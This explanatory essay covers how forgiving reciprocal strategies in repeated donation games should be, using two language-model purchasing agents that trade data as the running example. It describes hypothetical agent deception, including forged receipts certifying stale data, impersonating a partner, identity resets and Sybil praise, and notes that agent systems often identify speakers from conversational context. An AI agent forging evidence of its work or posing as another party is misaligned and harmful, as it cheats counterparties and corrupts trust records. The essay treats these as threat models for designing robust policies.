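# How forgiving AI agents should be when identities and actions can be faked

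## The repeated game and four ways to fake in it

Reciprocity means answering help with help and refusal with refusal. Game theorists use it to explain how self-interested parties can cooperate without a court or contract to enforce the arrangement. Each party gives something up today because it expects to meet the other again. Forgiveness is the part of a reciprocal policy that determines how to respond after the other side fails to help. An agent that never forgives can lose a good partner over one accident, but if it always forgives, its partner has no reason to behave. Most of the theory assumes that each party knows whom it met and, allowing for some error, what the other did. Software agents that trade over a network often know neither for certain, and someone may profit from misleading them.

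Suppose two firms each run a purchasing agent, a program that uses a language model to buy supplies. Every morning, agent A sends agent B the prices that suppliers quoted the day before, and agent B sends agent A current delivery times from shipping companies. Trade of roughly this kind already exists. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of trading agents, describes a payment protocol called x402 that lets an agent buy a data feed with no human involved. The server answers the agent's request with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and then sends the request again.

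One Tuesday the file from B is useless because the delivery times in it are a month old. B's export job may have crashed. B may have resent an old file to avoid making a new one. B may have resent an old file and attached a forged receipt from a testing service certifying that the data is fresh. Or B may have done its work properly while a stranger sent A the junk under B's name. A now has to decide what to send on Wednesday. Retaliating makes sense if B cheated, but it does harm if B's export job crashed, and it punishes an innocent party if a stranger sent the file.

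### The payoffs

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the four payoffs their usual names. Each player gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, mentions a second condition that theorists usually add, R > (S + T)/2, which ensures that steady cooperation is better for both players than taking turns exploiting each other.

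The donation game is a simpler version with only two numbers, a cost c and a larger benefit b. As defined in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024), a player who cooperates incurs the cost c to give the other player the benefit b, and a player who defects does nothing. Here b = 3 and c = 1 throughout, so a good file has a cost of 1 to the agent that prepares it and a benefit of 3 to the agent that receives it.

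| A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 (R) | 2 (R) |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 (S) | 3 (T) |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 (T) | −1 (S) |
| Defect | Defect | 0 (P) | 0 (P) |

The donation game is convenient because each player's move has a fixed effect on each payoff. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by exactly 1 and lowers the partner's by exactly 3, whatever the partner does.

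### Meeting again, and forgiving

If A and B met only once, both would defect. Repetition changes this, provided that neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in the last round whatever had happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round would then gain them nothing later, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The usual approach is to set a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance after each round that the same two parties meet again. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9.

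An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last observed move. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat and B considers cheating once and then going back to cooperation. B saves 1 in the round when it cheats. If there is another round, A withholds its file and B loses 3. A then sees that B cooperated and cooperates again. Cheating therefore changes B's expected total by 1 − 3δ, which is a loss whenever δ is above one third. The general condition Axelrod quotes for tit-for-tat gives the same threshold with these payoffs, and it covers every other way B might play, including defecting forever.

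Generous tit-for-tat differs from plain tit-for-tat only after an observed defection, when the agent still cooperates with a fixed probability g, the forgiveness level. At g = 0 the rule is plain tit-for-tat, and at g = 1 it is unconditional cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models against a generous tit-for-tat opponent with g set to 10 per cent. Because the forgiveness is random, B can know that A overlooks one defection in ten on average but can't predict which ones.

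### Errors in acting and errors in seeing

Honest partners can make two kinds of error. In an error in acting, a player means to cooperate but defects. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives lack of resources as an example, and B's crashed export job is another. A doesn't get its data, so the defection is real, and A observes it correctly. In an error in seeing, B sends a good file, but A's software misreads the date column.

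After an error in acting, both parties can agree on the facts, and the one at fault may know it was at fault. Contrite tit-for-tat uses this. As Axelrod describes it, a player does not retaliate when the partner's defection follows the player's own unintended one. After an error in seeing, neither player has reason to think it was at fault, so neither is contrite. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) models this by giving each player a private signal, good or bad, about the other's move. After such an error, A's log shows B defecting on Tuesday, while B's log shows B cooperating. When A withholds its file on Wednesday, B sees an unprovoked defection, and if B plays tit-for-tat too, it retaliates on Thursday. A single error can keep two such players trading defections for a long time.

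An agent can misread an act in two ways, and each needs its own error rate. The false alarm rate, α, is the chance that it takes a cooperative act for a defection. The missed defection rate, β, is the chance that it takes a defection for cooperation. Models often simplify this. Pal and colleagues use one rate for both errors and apply it only to onlookers, assuming that players never misjudge a game they took part in. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) has a version with only missed defections. Neither simplification suits A and B. A can easily misjudge its own dealings, because it can receive a file without knowing whether the file is sound. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), Perret, Han and colleagues point out that a tit-for-tat player must find out whether its partner's last move was cooperative before copying it, and that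 a buyer may spend considerable time telling genuine goods from fakes.

α, β and g determine how likely A is to cooperate after each of B's moves. If B cooperated, A cooperates in the next round unless it raises a false alarm and doesn't forgive it, which gives a probability of 1 − α(1 − g). If B defected, A still cooperates if it misses the defection, or if it notices and forgives, which gives a probability of β + (1 − β)g. For illustration, suppose that α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and g = 0.3. A then cooperates about 97 per cent of the time after B has cooperated and 44 per cent of the time after B has defected, and that difference is B's only incentive to cooperate.

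### Four kinds of fakery

Each kind of fakery attacks that gap in its own way.

Forged evidence of good conduct raises β. B skips the work and attaches a false certificate, and A logs a cooperative act. If forgery raises β from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example, A cooperates after 72 per cent of B's defections instead of 44. The increase comes from A recording fewer defections, while its willingness to forgive stays the same. The forgery could be a receipt, a test result, a work log or anything else that A accepts instead of checking for itself.

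Impersonation of a partner raises α. A stranger who acts under B's name may want A's file without giving anything in return, or may want A and B to fall out. Either way, A records a defection by B on a day when B cooperated. If this happens often enough to raise α from 0.05 to 0.25, A's rate of cooperation after B cooperates drops from about 97 per cent to about 83 per cent. B then benefits less from honesty and may not know why. Such deception is fairly easy to attempt with present agents. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agent systems often identify a speaker from conversational context and role descriptions, where older distributed systems would require cryptographic proof.

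An identity reset lets a defector escape punishment without changing either error rate. B cheats on Tuesday under its own name, then returns on Wednesday as a new customer under another. Even if A saw the defection and resolved never to forgive it, that resolution applies only to the abandoned name. Because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, the newcomer is certain to get A's file. In the sum above, B keeps the 1 it saved and avoids the 3δ loss. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes this move and notes that on the internet it may take only a few keystrokes. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) notes that other writers call it whitewashing, re-entry or the change of identities problem. B gives up any good record attached to the old name, so the value of a reset depends on how A treats strangers.

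Sybil identities are many names that one party secretly runs. They accomplish little in a game between A and B alone, because A's log of its own dealings with B doesn't depend on anyone else's reports. They matter once A consults third parties, as it must when it first meets a partner. If B controls ten names, all ten can praise B, so that A mistakes a habitual defector for a cooperator, or they can accuse an honest rival. Sybil identities can thus cause missed defections or false alarms by corrupting the records that other agents supply. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term in the context of computer networks that guard against a bad machine by giving several machines the same job. This precaution fails if the machines are really all one machine.

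Cryptography deals with only one of the three identity problems, impersonation. Douceur separates three properties of an electronic identity: it can be persistent, unforgeable and distinct. A name that B derives from a cryptographic key is persistent, because B can use it again tomorrow, and unforgeable, because nobody without the key can sign as B. A stranger therefore can't pose as B, so long as B keeps the key secret and A checks the signature. But B can generate a second key. If B uses its keys one after another, it has an identity reset, and if it uses them side by side, it has Sybil identities. In both cases A lacks distinctness, the assurance that two names belong to two parties. Signatures also don't prevent forged evidence of good conduct, since B can sign a worthless file as easily as a good one.

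### Why a faker is not noise

Forgery and impersonation show up in the model as higher values of β and α, but a faker chooses when to strike, so it is a mistake to measure the error rates and set g as if the errors were random. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast ordinary unreliable machinery, which they call Murphy's computer, with a system controlled by an opponent who gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". The donation game hides some of this difference by making every round worth the same. In real trade some days matter more than others, and B would benefit from saving its best forgery for the day when a good file costs the most to make.

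A faker can also study the forgiveness rule and exploit it. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, which is sensible when the defections come from random crashes. But a partner who understands the rule can defect every other round and never meet retaliation. That partner alternates between 3 and 2, averaging 2.5 a round instead of the 2 from honest cooperation, while the patient agent averages 0.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents the randomness in generous tit-for-tat as a way around this trade-off between generosity and exploitability, because no schedule of defections is safe when forgiveness depends on chance. A faker can exploit rules about checking in the same way. Perret and colleagues define a strategy that checks the partner every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, and only occasionally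 after that. They also define a strategy that exploits it by cooperating until the record is good enough and then defecting.

Accident rates, by contrast, do not depend on A's policy. *Schneider on Security* makes the general point that component failures come from natural events at rates nobody controls, while operators' errors vary with training and interface design. B's export job crashes equally often whether A forgives nothing or everything. Fakers, however, do respond to A's policy. The more forgiving A is, the more B gains from plain defection and the less it needs a forged receipt. If A is strict, a successful forgery is worth more because it averts a more certain punishment. Strictness also helps a stranger who wants A and B to quarrel, since A is then certain to retaliate if it believes that a junk file sent under B's name came from B. So where fakers are at work, A cannot treat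 α and β as constants when choosing g, because both depend partly on that choice.

Computer scientists have run into a related difficulty with the Byzantine failure model, in which some fraction of the machines in a network may behave in any way. *Byzantine Failures and Security* (Gaertner, 2003) recounts that the model began as a way to analyse severe hardware faults in aircraft control and later became a tool against malicious attackers. The paper's subtitle is a warning that "Arbitrary is not (always) Random". The model still needs a limit on how many machines misbehave at once. Such a limit is plausible when hardware faults are independent, but an attacker who has found one flaw can use it on every machine that shares it.

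Some fakers are not after the payoffs in the table. Friedman and Resnick distinguish honest players who "tremble", for example by hitting the wrong key, from malicious players who enjoy seeing others suffer. The B of this section only wants as much as it can get, and it will behave well if that earns a higher payoff, so a suitable g can keep it honest. No choice of g will deter a malicious player, because it does not weigh the 1 it saves against the 3 it may lose.

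## How much forgiveness ordinary mistakes require

A single misread file can start a lasting cycle of retaliation between two honest tit-for-tat players. The table shows what A and B do each day after A misreads B's good file on Tuesday.

| Day | A's move | B's move | What A logs about B | What B logs about A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defected (misread) | Cooperated |
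| Wednesday | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperated | Defected |
| Thursday | Cooperate | Defect | Defected | Cooperated |
| Friday | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperated | Defected |

Saturday repeats Thursday, Sunday repeats Friday, and so on. Each agent now alternates between 3 and −1, averaging 1 a day instead of 2. One error has halved both incomes, even though both agents have followed the rule ever since.

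A second misreading can leave both agents defecting every day. If A also misreads B's good file on Friday, both defect on Saturday, A because it believes that B defected and B because A really did. After that, each sees the other defect and responds in kind. Further false alarms can't end the mutual defection, since they only make cooperation look like defection. It ends only if one agent mistakes a defection for cooperation.

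In the long run, two tit-for-tat players therefore each cooperate in a share β/(α + β) of rounds, which is one half if the two errors are equally common and zero if there are only false alarms. This share depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, so making both errors a hundred times rarer leaves it unchanged. Rarer errors start fewer quarrels, but each quarrel lasts longer because only another error can end it. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's*, prove the matching result that two almost perfect tit-for-tat players can average any payoff between P and R, however small their chances of error.

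### How much generosity is safe

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that any noise, however slight, makes tit-for-tat perform drastically worse. Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without risking exploitation. In the example, A might forgive on Wednesday, so that the quarrel never starts. If A retaliates instead, B might end the quarrel on Thursday, or A might on Friday.

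How generous A can safely be depends on what B could gain by abusing that generosity. Suppose A plays generous tit-for-tat, nobody makes errors, and the game never ends.

If B cheats once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains T − R in the round when it cheats. In the next round, A retaliates with probability 1 − g, and if it does, B gets S instead of R. B gains nothing on average by cheating as long as T − R is no more than (1 − g)(R − S), so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

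If B defects forever, A cooperates in a share g of the rounds, so B averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than the R it would get from steady cooperation if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P).

Because A's move depends only on B's last move, these two checks cover everything else B might try. Both must hold, so the safe ceiling is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves attribute this formula to Molander. With the payoffs Axelrod used in his computer tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so g can be at most 1/3. At that limit, a partner who defects now and then is a greater danger than one who always defects. A permanent defector averages only about 2.3 points per round, while a partner who defects every other round averages 3, the same as for cooperating.

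In the donation game the two terms both equal 1 − c/b, because defecting saves c whatever the partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is two thirds. If the game may end, B saves c now by defecting but loses b later only if there is another round (probability δ) and A doesn't forgive (probability 1 − g). Deterring B then requires c ≤ δ(1 − g)b, which lowers the ceiling on g to 1 − c/(δb). With the same b and c, the ceiling is 0.63 at δ = 0.9, one third at δ = 0.5 and zero at δ = 1/3. Below δ = 1/3, even plain tit-for-tat doesn't deter B.

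A should stay some way below the ceiling. In an endless donation game, a player exactly at the ceiling gives every partner the same average payoff, b − c, whatever the partner does. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call strategies with this property equalizers. A player facing one has no reason to prefer any strategy over another, so if A were at the ceiling, B would lose nothing by cheating. At g = 0.6, each act of cheating would lower B's payoff by a net 0.2, and at g = 1/3 by a net 1.

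### Generosity under selection

Molander compared strategies pair by pair. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund put many strategies into one population and let the successful ones multiply. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, each strategy consisted of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the partner cooperated and one of cooperating after the partner defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 such pairs at random and added the pair 0.99 and 0.01, which is tit-for-tat with a small chance of error. All 100 strategies began with equal shares of the population, and in each generation a strategy's share grew or shrank according to its payoff. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

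Without a strategy close to tit-for-tat, most runs ended in near-universal defection. When such a strategy was present, defectors still took over at first, but they ran out of victims. The few remaining reciprocators did well with one another and drove the defectors out. Tit-for-tat then lost its lead to the strategy that came closest to always cooperating after cooperation and cooperating after a third of defections, and evolution stopped. Nowak and Sigmund called tit-for-tat "the pivot, rather than the aim, of an evolution towards cooperation."

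Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 121 evenly spaced strategies and found that generosity rose in steps. Near-tit-for-tat had eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Strategies with forgiveness levels of 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 took over in turn, stopping at the last value on the grid below the ceiling. Each strategy could replace the one before it because it recovered sooner from retaliation set off by mistakes, and with the defectors gone, its extra generosity lowered its score only slightly.

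Grim's run casts doubt on this account of how generosity would arise in a real population. While defectors dominated, the 0.2 strategy fell to less than a millionth of its original share and the 0.3 strategy to less than a trillionth. A strategy can recover from so small a share in a simulation, but Grim calculates that a real population would need a hundred trillion individuals for a single 0.3 player to survive. In any smaller population, somebody would have to introduce the generosity on purpose. The ceiling also assumes that everyone can meet everyone. When Grim placed players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, the best forgiveness level appeared to be 2/3, twice the ceiling for those payoffs. Nowak and Sigmund's run used a fixed list of strategies without mutation, so it could not show a generous population drifting towards unconditional cooperation.

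### What each point of forgiveness buys

The ceiling says how much forgiveness A can afford. How much it needs depends on the error rates. Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which each of two generous tit-for-tat players cooperates. A player sees cooperation in two cases: the partner cooperated and there was no false alarm, which happens in a share (1 − α)x of rounds, or the partner defected and the player missed it, which happens in a share β(1 − x). The player then cooperates for certain, and in all other rounds it cooperates with probability g. Therefore

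x = g + (1 − g)[(1 − α)x + β(1 − x)],

and solving for x gives

x = [g + (1 − g)β] / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − α − β)].

The table uses α = 0.05 and β = 0, so one good file in twenty looks bad and no bad file looks good. The last two columns give average payoffs per round with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Forgiveness level g | Retaliations per false alarm | Cooperation rate x | Payoff of each honest player | Payoff of a permanent defector |
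| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

The first small increases in forgiveness help most because they shorten quarrels the most. After a false alarm, A retaliates with probability 1 − g, where g is the forgiveness level, B answers that retaliation with probability 1 − g, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g. Raising g from 0 to 0.1 cuts an endless quarrel to nine retaliations on average. Raising it to one third reduces the average to two, and doubling it again to two thirds reduces the average only to 0.5.

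A permanent defector's gain from forgiveness doesn't level off in this way. It rises by 0.03 a round for every percentage point of forgiveness added. An agent that only needs to survive accidents can therefore set its forgiveness well below the ceiling and keep most of the benefit. In the last row, the defector already does slightly better than an honest player because false alarms have lowered the ceiling from 0.67 to about 0.65. Forged evidence can lower it much further.

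These long-run figures understate how often tit-for-tat players cooperate in shorter games, because each new game opens with cooperation and ends any earlier retaliation. With δ = 0.9 and the same error rates, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 69 per cent of rounds on average, while generous players cooperate in 82 per cent at g = 0.1 and 93 per cent at g = 1/3. Longer relationships need more forgiveness, and they can also sustain more of it because the upper limit on g rises with δ.

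A player that misses a defection carries on as if it had forgiven it, so missed defections can end a quarrel too. If β is also 0.05, two plain tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time instead of never. But a cheat benefits from missed defections just as it does from forgiveness.

### Repairs that use more information

Generous tit-for-tat needs very little information. A only has to remember what it saw B do last, and it forgives at random because it can't tell whether a defection was an accident. Other repairs handle some errors better by using more information, but each fails when that information is wrong or missing.

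Contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues credit to Robert Sugden, relies on a shared record of whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects keeps good standing only if it was in good standing and its partner was not, because the defection then counts as justified. Each player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. If B's export job crashes on Tuesday, B loses its good standing. On Wednesday A justifiably withholds its file, while B sends its own and accepts the punishment. By Thursday both are in good standing and cooperating again, after a single retaliation.

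This rule fails when an agent misreads a file, because the two agents' records then disagree and each considers its own retaliation justified. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the agents fall into the same alternation as two plain tit-for-tat players. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same difficulty in human conflicts, where neither side will apologise because each believes the other owes the apology. That work also notes that formal theories of cooperation usually assume that both players know the true history of the game.

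Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, doesn't require the players to agree on who was at fault. A player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. After A misreads Tuesday's file, A defects on Wednesday while B cooperates. Both see that their moves differed, so they both defect on Thursday. They have now made the same move, so they both cooperate on Friday. A crashed export job leads to the same quick recovery. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that this rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations that included mutation.

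Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against defectors, whatever the kind of error. It tries cooperation again after a round of mutual defection, so, as *The Pavlov Strategy* notes, it cooperates with an unconditional defector half the time. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the rule is stable only if T + δP is less than R + δR, meaning that cheating once and then going through a round of mutual defection must be worse than two rounds of cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds whenever the continuation probability δ is above one half, but with Axelrod's payoffs it fails for every δ below 1.

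Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on timing. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) studies players who take turns, as A and B would if B read A's file each morning before preparing its own. One error then sends two win-stay, lose-shift players into a repeating cycle of six turns, four of them defections. Another rule, which defects only after its partner has exploited it, recovers from an error when players take turns but gets stuck when they move at the same time. A designer would have to know in what order the messages will arrive before choosing either rule.

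Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and retaliates after two in a row. With α = 0.05 and independent errors, the chance of two successive false alarms is only 1 in 400, and even then the single retaliation that follows doesn't provoke another. But a partner can exploit the rule by defecting every other day, and it also handles honest errors badly when they come in runs, as software faults often do. Suppose that B's export job is down from Monday to Thursday. After two missed days, A stops sending its files on Wednesday. By Friday the job works again, but each agent has seen two defections in a row from the other, and both defect from then on. After a three-day outage they would have recovered. Generous players would eventually recover from an outage of any length, because they have another chance to forgive in every round.

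The best repair also depends on the partners. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, simulation and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster among players that had. The noise they studied consisted of errors in acting, which suits contrition. An agent that trades with strangers can't count on them to know the rules of standing, and it will often err in seeing what a partner did. Both are reasons to prefer plain generosity.

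### What people do when moves go wrong

Experiments with people support a little generosity. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar asked participants to decide how many coins to give a partner whose responses were programmed. Random errors reduced cooperation when the partner returned as many coins as it had received, but returning one more coin overcame this effect.

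In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what people do when both sides are free to choose. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played repeated donation games for money through a computer. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the four main versions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the actual move their partner made, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was intended.

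The versions had different benefit-to-cost ratios. The table shows results from the last four games of each session, next to the error-free safe ceiling, 1 − c/(δb), for the same payoffs.

| b/c | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Error-free safe ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% | 24% |
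| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 43% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 54% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 71% |

In three of the four versions of the game that Fudenberg and colleagues tested, about two thirds of players forgave the first defection. In the fourth, where b/c = 1.5, the errors left no way to sustain cooperation among self-interested players. The paper gives two different figures for how many players forgave the first defection in that version, both far below two thirds.

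A player who overlooked every defection at that rate would exceed the ceiling at ratios of 2 and 2.5, even before allowing for errors. But people overlooked first defections far more readily than they resumed cooperating after it had broken down. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and found that most of this patience came from players who remembered more than one round, and little from random forgiveness. At b/c = 4, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-two-tats, with an estimated share of 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for plain tit-for-tat. By keeping count, people could overlook an isolated defection and still respond to repeated ones.

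Players also responded to the errors. In a control version at b/c = 4 with no errors, only 42 per cent of players overlooked the first defection. The figure was 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with a rate of 1/8. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that it was higher at the lower error rate and did not explain why. Kindness doesn't seem to account for the patience, since players who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection.

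Nobody appeared to play win-stay, lose-shift, even at b/c = 4, where it would have been stable. *The Pavlov Strategy* cites an earlier experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in which 70 per cent of people seemed to use something like it. The rule requires cooperating after mutual defection, but Fudenberg and colleagues point out that those participants rarely did, so they may have been slow to forgive instead.

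Forgiving strategies scored well. At b/c = 4, tit-for-two-tats had an expected total of 29.7 points a game against the mix of strategies people actually used, compared with 21.0 for unconditional defection. A player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have scored only 0.2 per cent more than one who played tit-for-two-tats throughout. At b/c = 2, where cooperation was worth less, the best exploitative strategy scored about 5 per cent more than the best cooperative one. Hardly anyone used such exploitative strategies. Some players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer, but the estimated share of that strategy never rose above 2 per cent.

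## How defectors invade forgiving populations

How well a forgiving strategy scores depends on the other strategies in the population, and that mix can change. If firms can see which purchasing agents earn the most, they will copy them, so successful policies spread and unsuccessful ones disappear. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. Its vocabulary comes from biology, but *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) notes that reproduction in such models can be cultural as well as genetic.

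The resident is the strategy that nearly everyone uses. Another strategy invades if a few agents using it earn more than the residents do. The resident is evolutionarily stable if every rare alternative earns less against residents than residents earn against each other, or earns the same but does worse against its own kind than residents do against it. Stable strategies needn't be cooperative. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that repeated games can sustain both cooperative and uncooperative strategies.

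### One turn of the cycle

In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player gives each partner one good file and gets nothing back, so it earns less than the defectors. But two tit-for-tat players who meet keep trading. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and no errors, each earns 20 over the expected ten rounds. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than defection once it exceeds one eighteenth of the population.

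In a small population, a single newcomer can pass such a threshold by luck. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that one tit-for-tat player in a population with 99 defectors eventually takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on payoffs.

Once defectors become rare, generous players replace tit-for-tat because they recover from mistakes sooner. Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation and Grim's repetition of it both went through this stage.

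Those simulations stopped there. If new strategies keep appearing, the next to spread is unconditional cooperation. When there are no errors and no defectors to exploit it, an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns exactly what they do, so its share changes only by chance, which biologists call drift. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) describes two things that give it an advantage. It saves the effort of interpreting its partner's last move, and it avoids feuds after errors. To illustrate the second advantage in the running example, with α = 0.05 and β = 0, residents at g = 1/3 average 1.82 a round with one another, while an unconditional cooperator among them averages 1.90.

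Defectors can then return. In an endless game without errors, a permanent defector gets 3 a round from unconditional cooperators and 3g from everyone else, while the cooperative players get 2. If unconditional cooperators count as g = 1, the defector does better once the population's average forgiveness level exceeds two thirds. This equals the safe ceiling, but here it applies to the average of everyone the defector might meet. If the other players use plain tit-for-tat, up to two thirds of the population can cooperate unconditionally before defectors gain. That limit falls to one half if the others play with g = 1/3, and to one sixth if they play with g = 0.6. Even a cautious agent can therefore be in a population that rewards defection, because other agents are too lenient.

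False alarms make this more likely. With α = 0.05 and residents at g = 1/3, selection alone would raise the share of unconditional cooperators to about 71 per cent if no defectors appeared. But defectors earn more than anyone else once that share reaches about 47 per cent. They may then take over completely and return the population to its starting state, depending on how many reciprocators are left to resist them.

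### How long cooperation lasts

How long each stage of the cycle lasts matters more than whether the cycle exists. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations of permanent defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. According to Toupo and colleagues, the model slightly lowered tit-for-tat's payoff because the strategy is more complex, and each strategy was equally likely to mutate into either of the others. The population went through the cycle just described. Permanent defection was the only strategy from which any departure lowered a player's payoff, yet the population could spend almost all its time near tit-for-tat.

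Mutation keeps the cycle going. Toupo and colleagues modelled an infinitely large population of defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, using Axelrod's payoffs. When tit-for-tat carried a payoff penalty and nothing mutated, defectors always took over eventually. With mutation, some combinations of penalty and mutation rate produced lasting cycles with a good deal of cooperation. Mutation in a single direction between any two of the strategies was enough. When tit-for-tat mutated into unconditional cooperation, the population could either settle into the cycle or end up all defectors, depending on the starting mix.

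The 2007 study by Imhof and colleagues reaches a less encouraging result with the same three strategies. It adds rare mistakes in players' actions to an endless donation game and assumes that mutations are also rare. A large population then spends nearly all its time in permanent defection. Unconditional cooperators can still replace tit-for-tat, and defectors can still replace unconditional cooperators. Neither chance falls to zero as the population grows. But the chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors shrinks exponentially with population size.

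Imhof and colleagues then added win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat. They calculated how a population of 10,000 would divide its time among the five strategies, with c = 1 and a baseline fitness of 10 added to everyone's payoff. The table shows the share of time spent on generous tit-for-tat and then the share spent on permanent defection.

| Benefit b | Safe ceiling, 1 − c/b | g = 0.1 | g = 1/3 | g = 1/2 |
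| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 63%, 36% | 4%, 95% | 1%, 98% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67%, 30% | 49%, 46% | 6%, 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 2%, 3% | 5%, 2% | 2%, 2% |

In the first two rows, generous players do well when their forgiveness is far below the ceiling and almost disappear when it is at the ceiling. At b = 2, raising g from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the time spent in permanent defection from 30 per cent to 89 per cent. At the ceiling, defectors no longer do worse than generous players, so even a few unconditional cooperators give defectors an advantage.

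In the last row, win-stay, lose-shift accounts for more than 90 per cent of the time, and for practically all of it at b = 3. It stops the cycle by exploiting unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against one, it gets a payoff of 3, treats that as a success and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't drift into the population.

Tit-for-tat helps win-stay, lose-shift get established. Against a permanent defector, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round, so it averages −c/2 and the defector averages b/2. When these are the only two strategies, win-stay, lose-shift needs b/c above 3 to prevail, and then only if payoff differences have a weak effect on who gets copied. When tit-for-tat is present to invade the defectors first, win-stay, lose-shift players only need to earn more from each other than a defector earns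 from one of them, which means b − c > b/2, or b/c above 2. But Imhof and colleagues say their findings don't hold when players take turns, because win-stay, lose-shift then fails to correct errors.

Results of this kind also depend on how new strategies arise. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that more mutation, and so more variety among players, favours cooperation. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation when they dropped the usual assumption that every mutation is equally likely. Neither pattern of mutation has an obvious counterpart among software agents, whose developers choose which new strategies to try.

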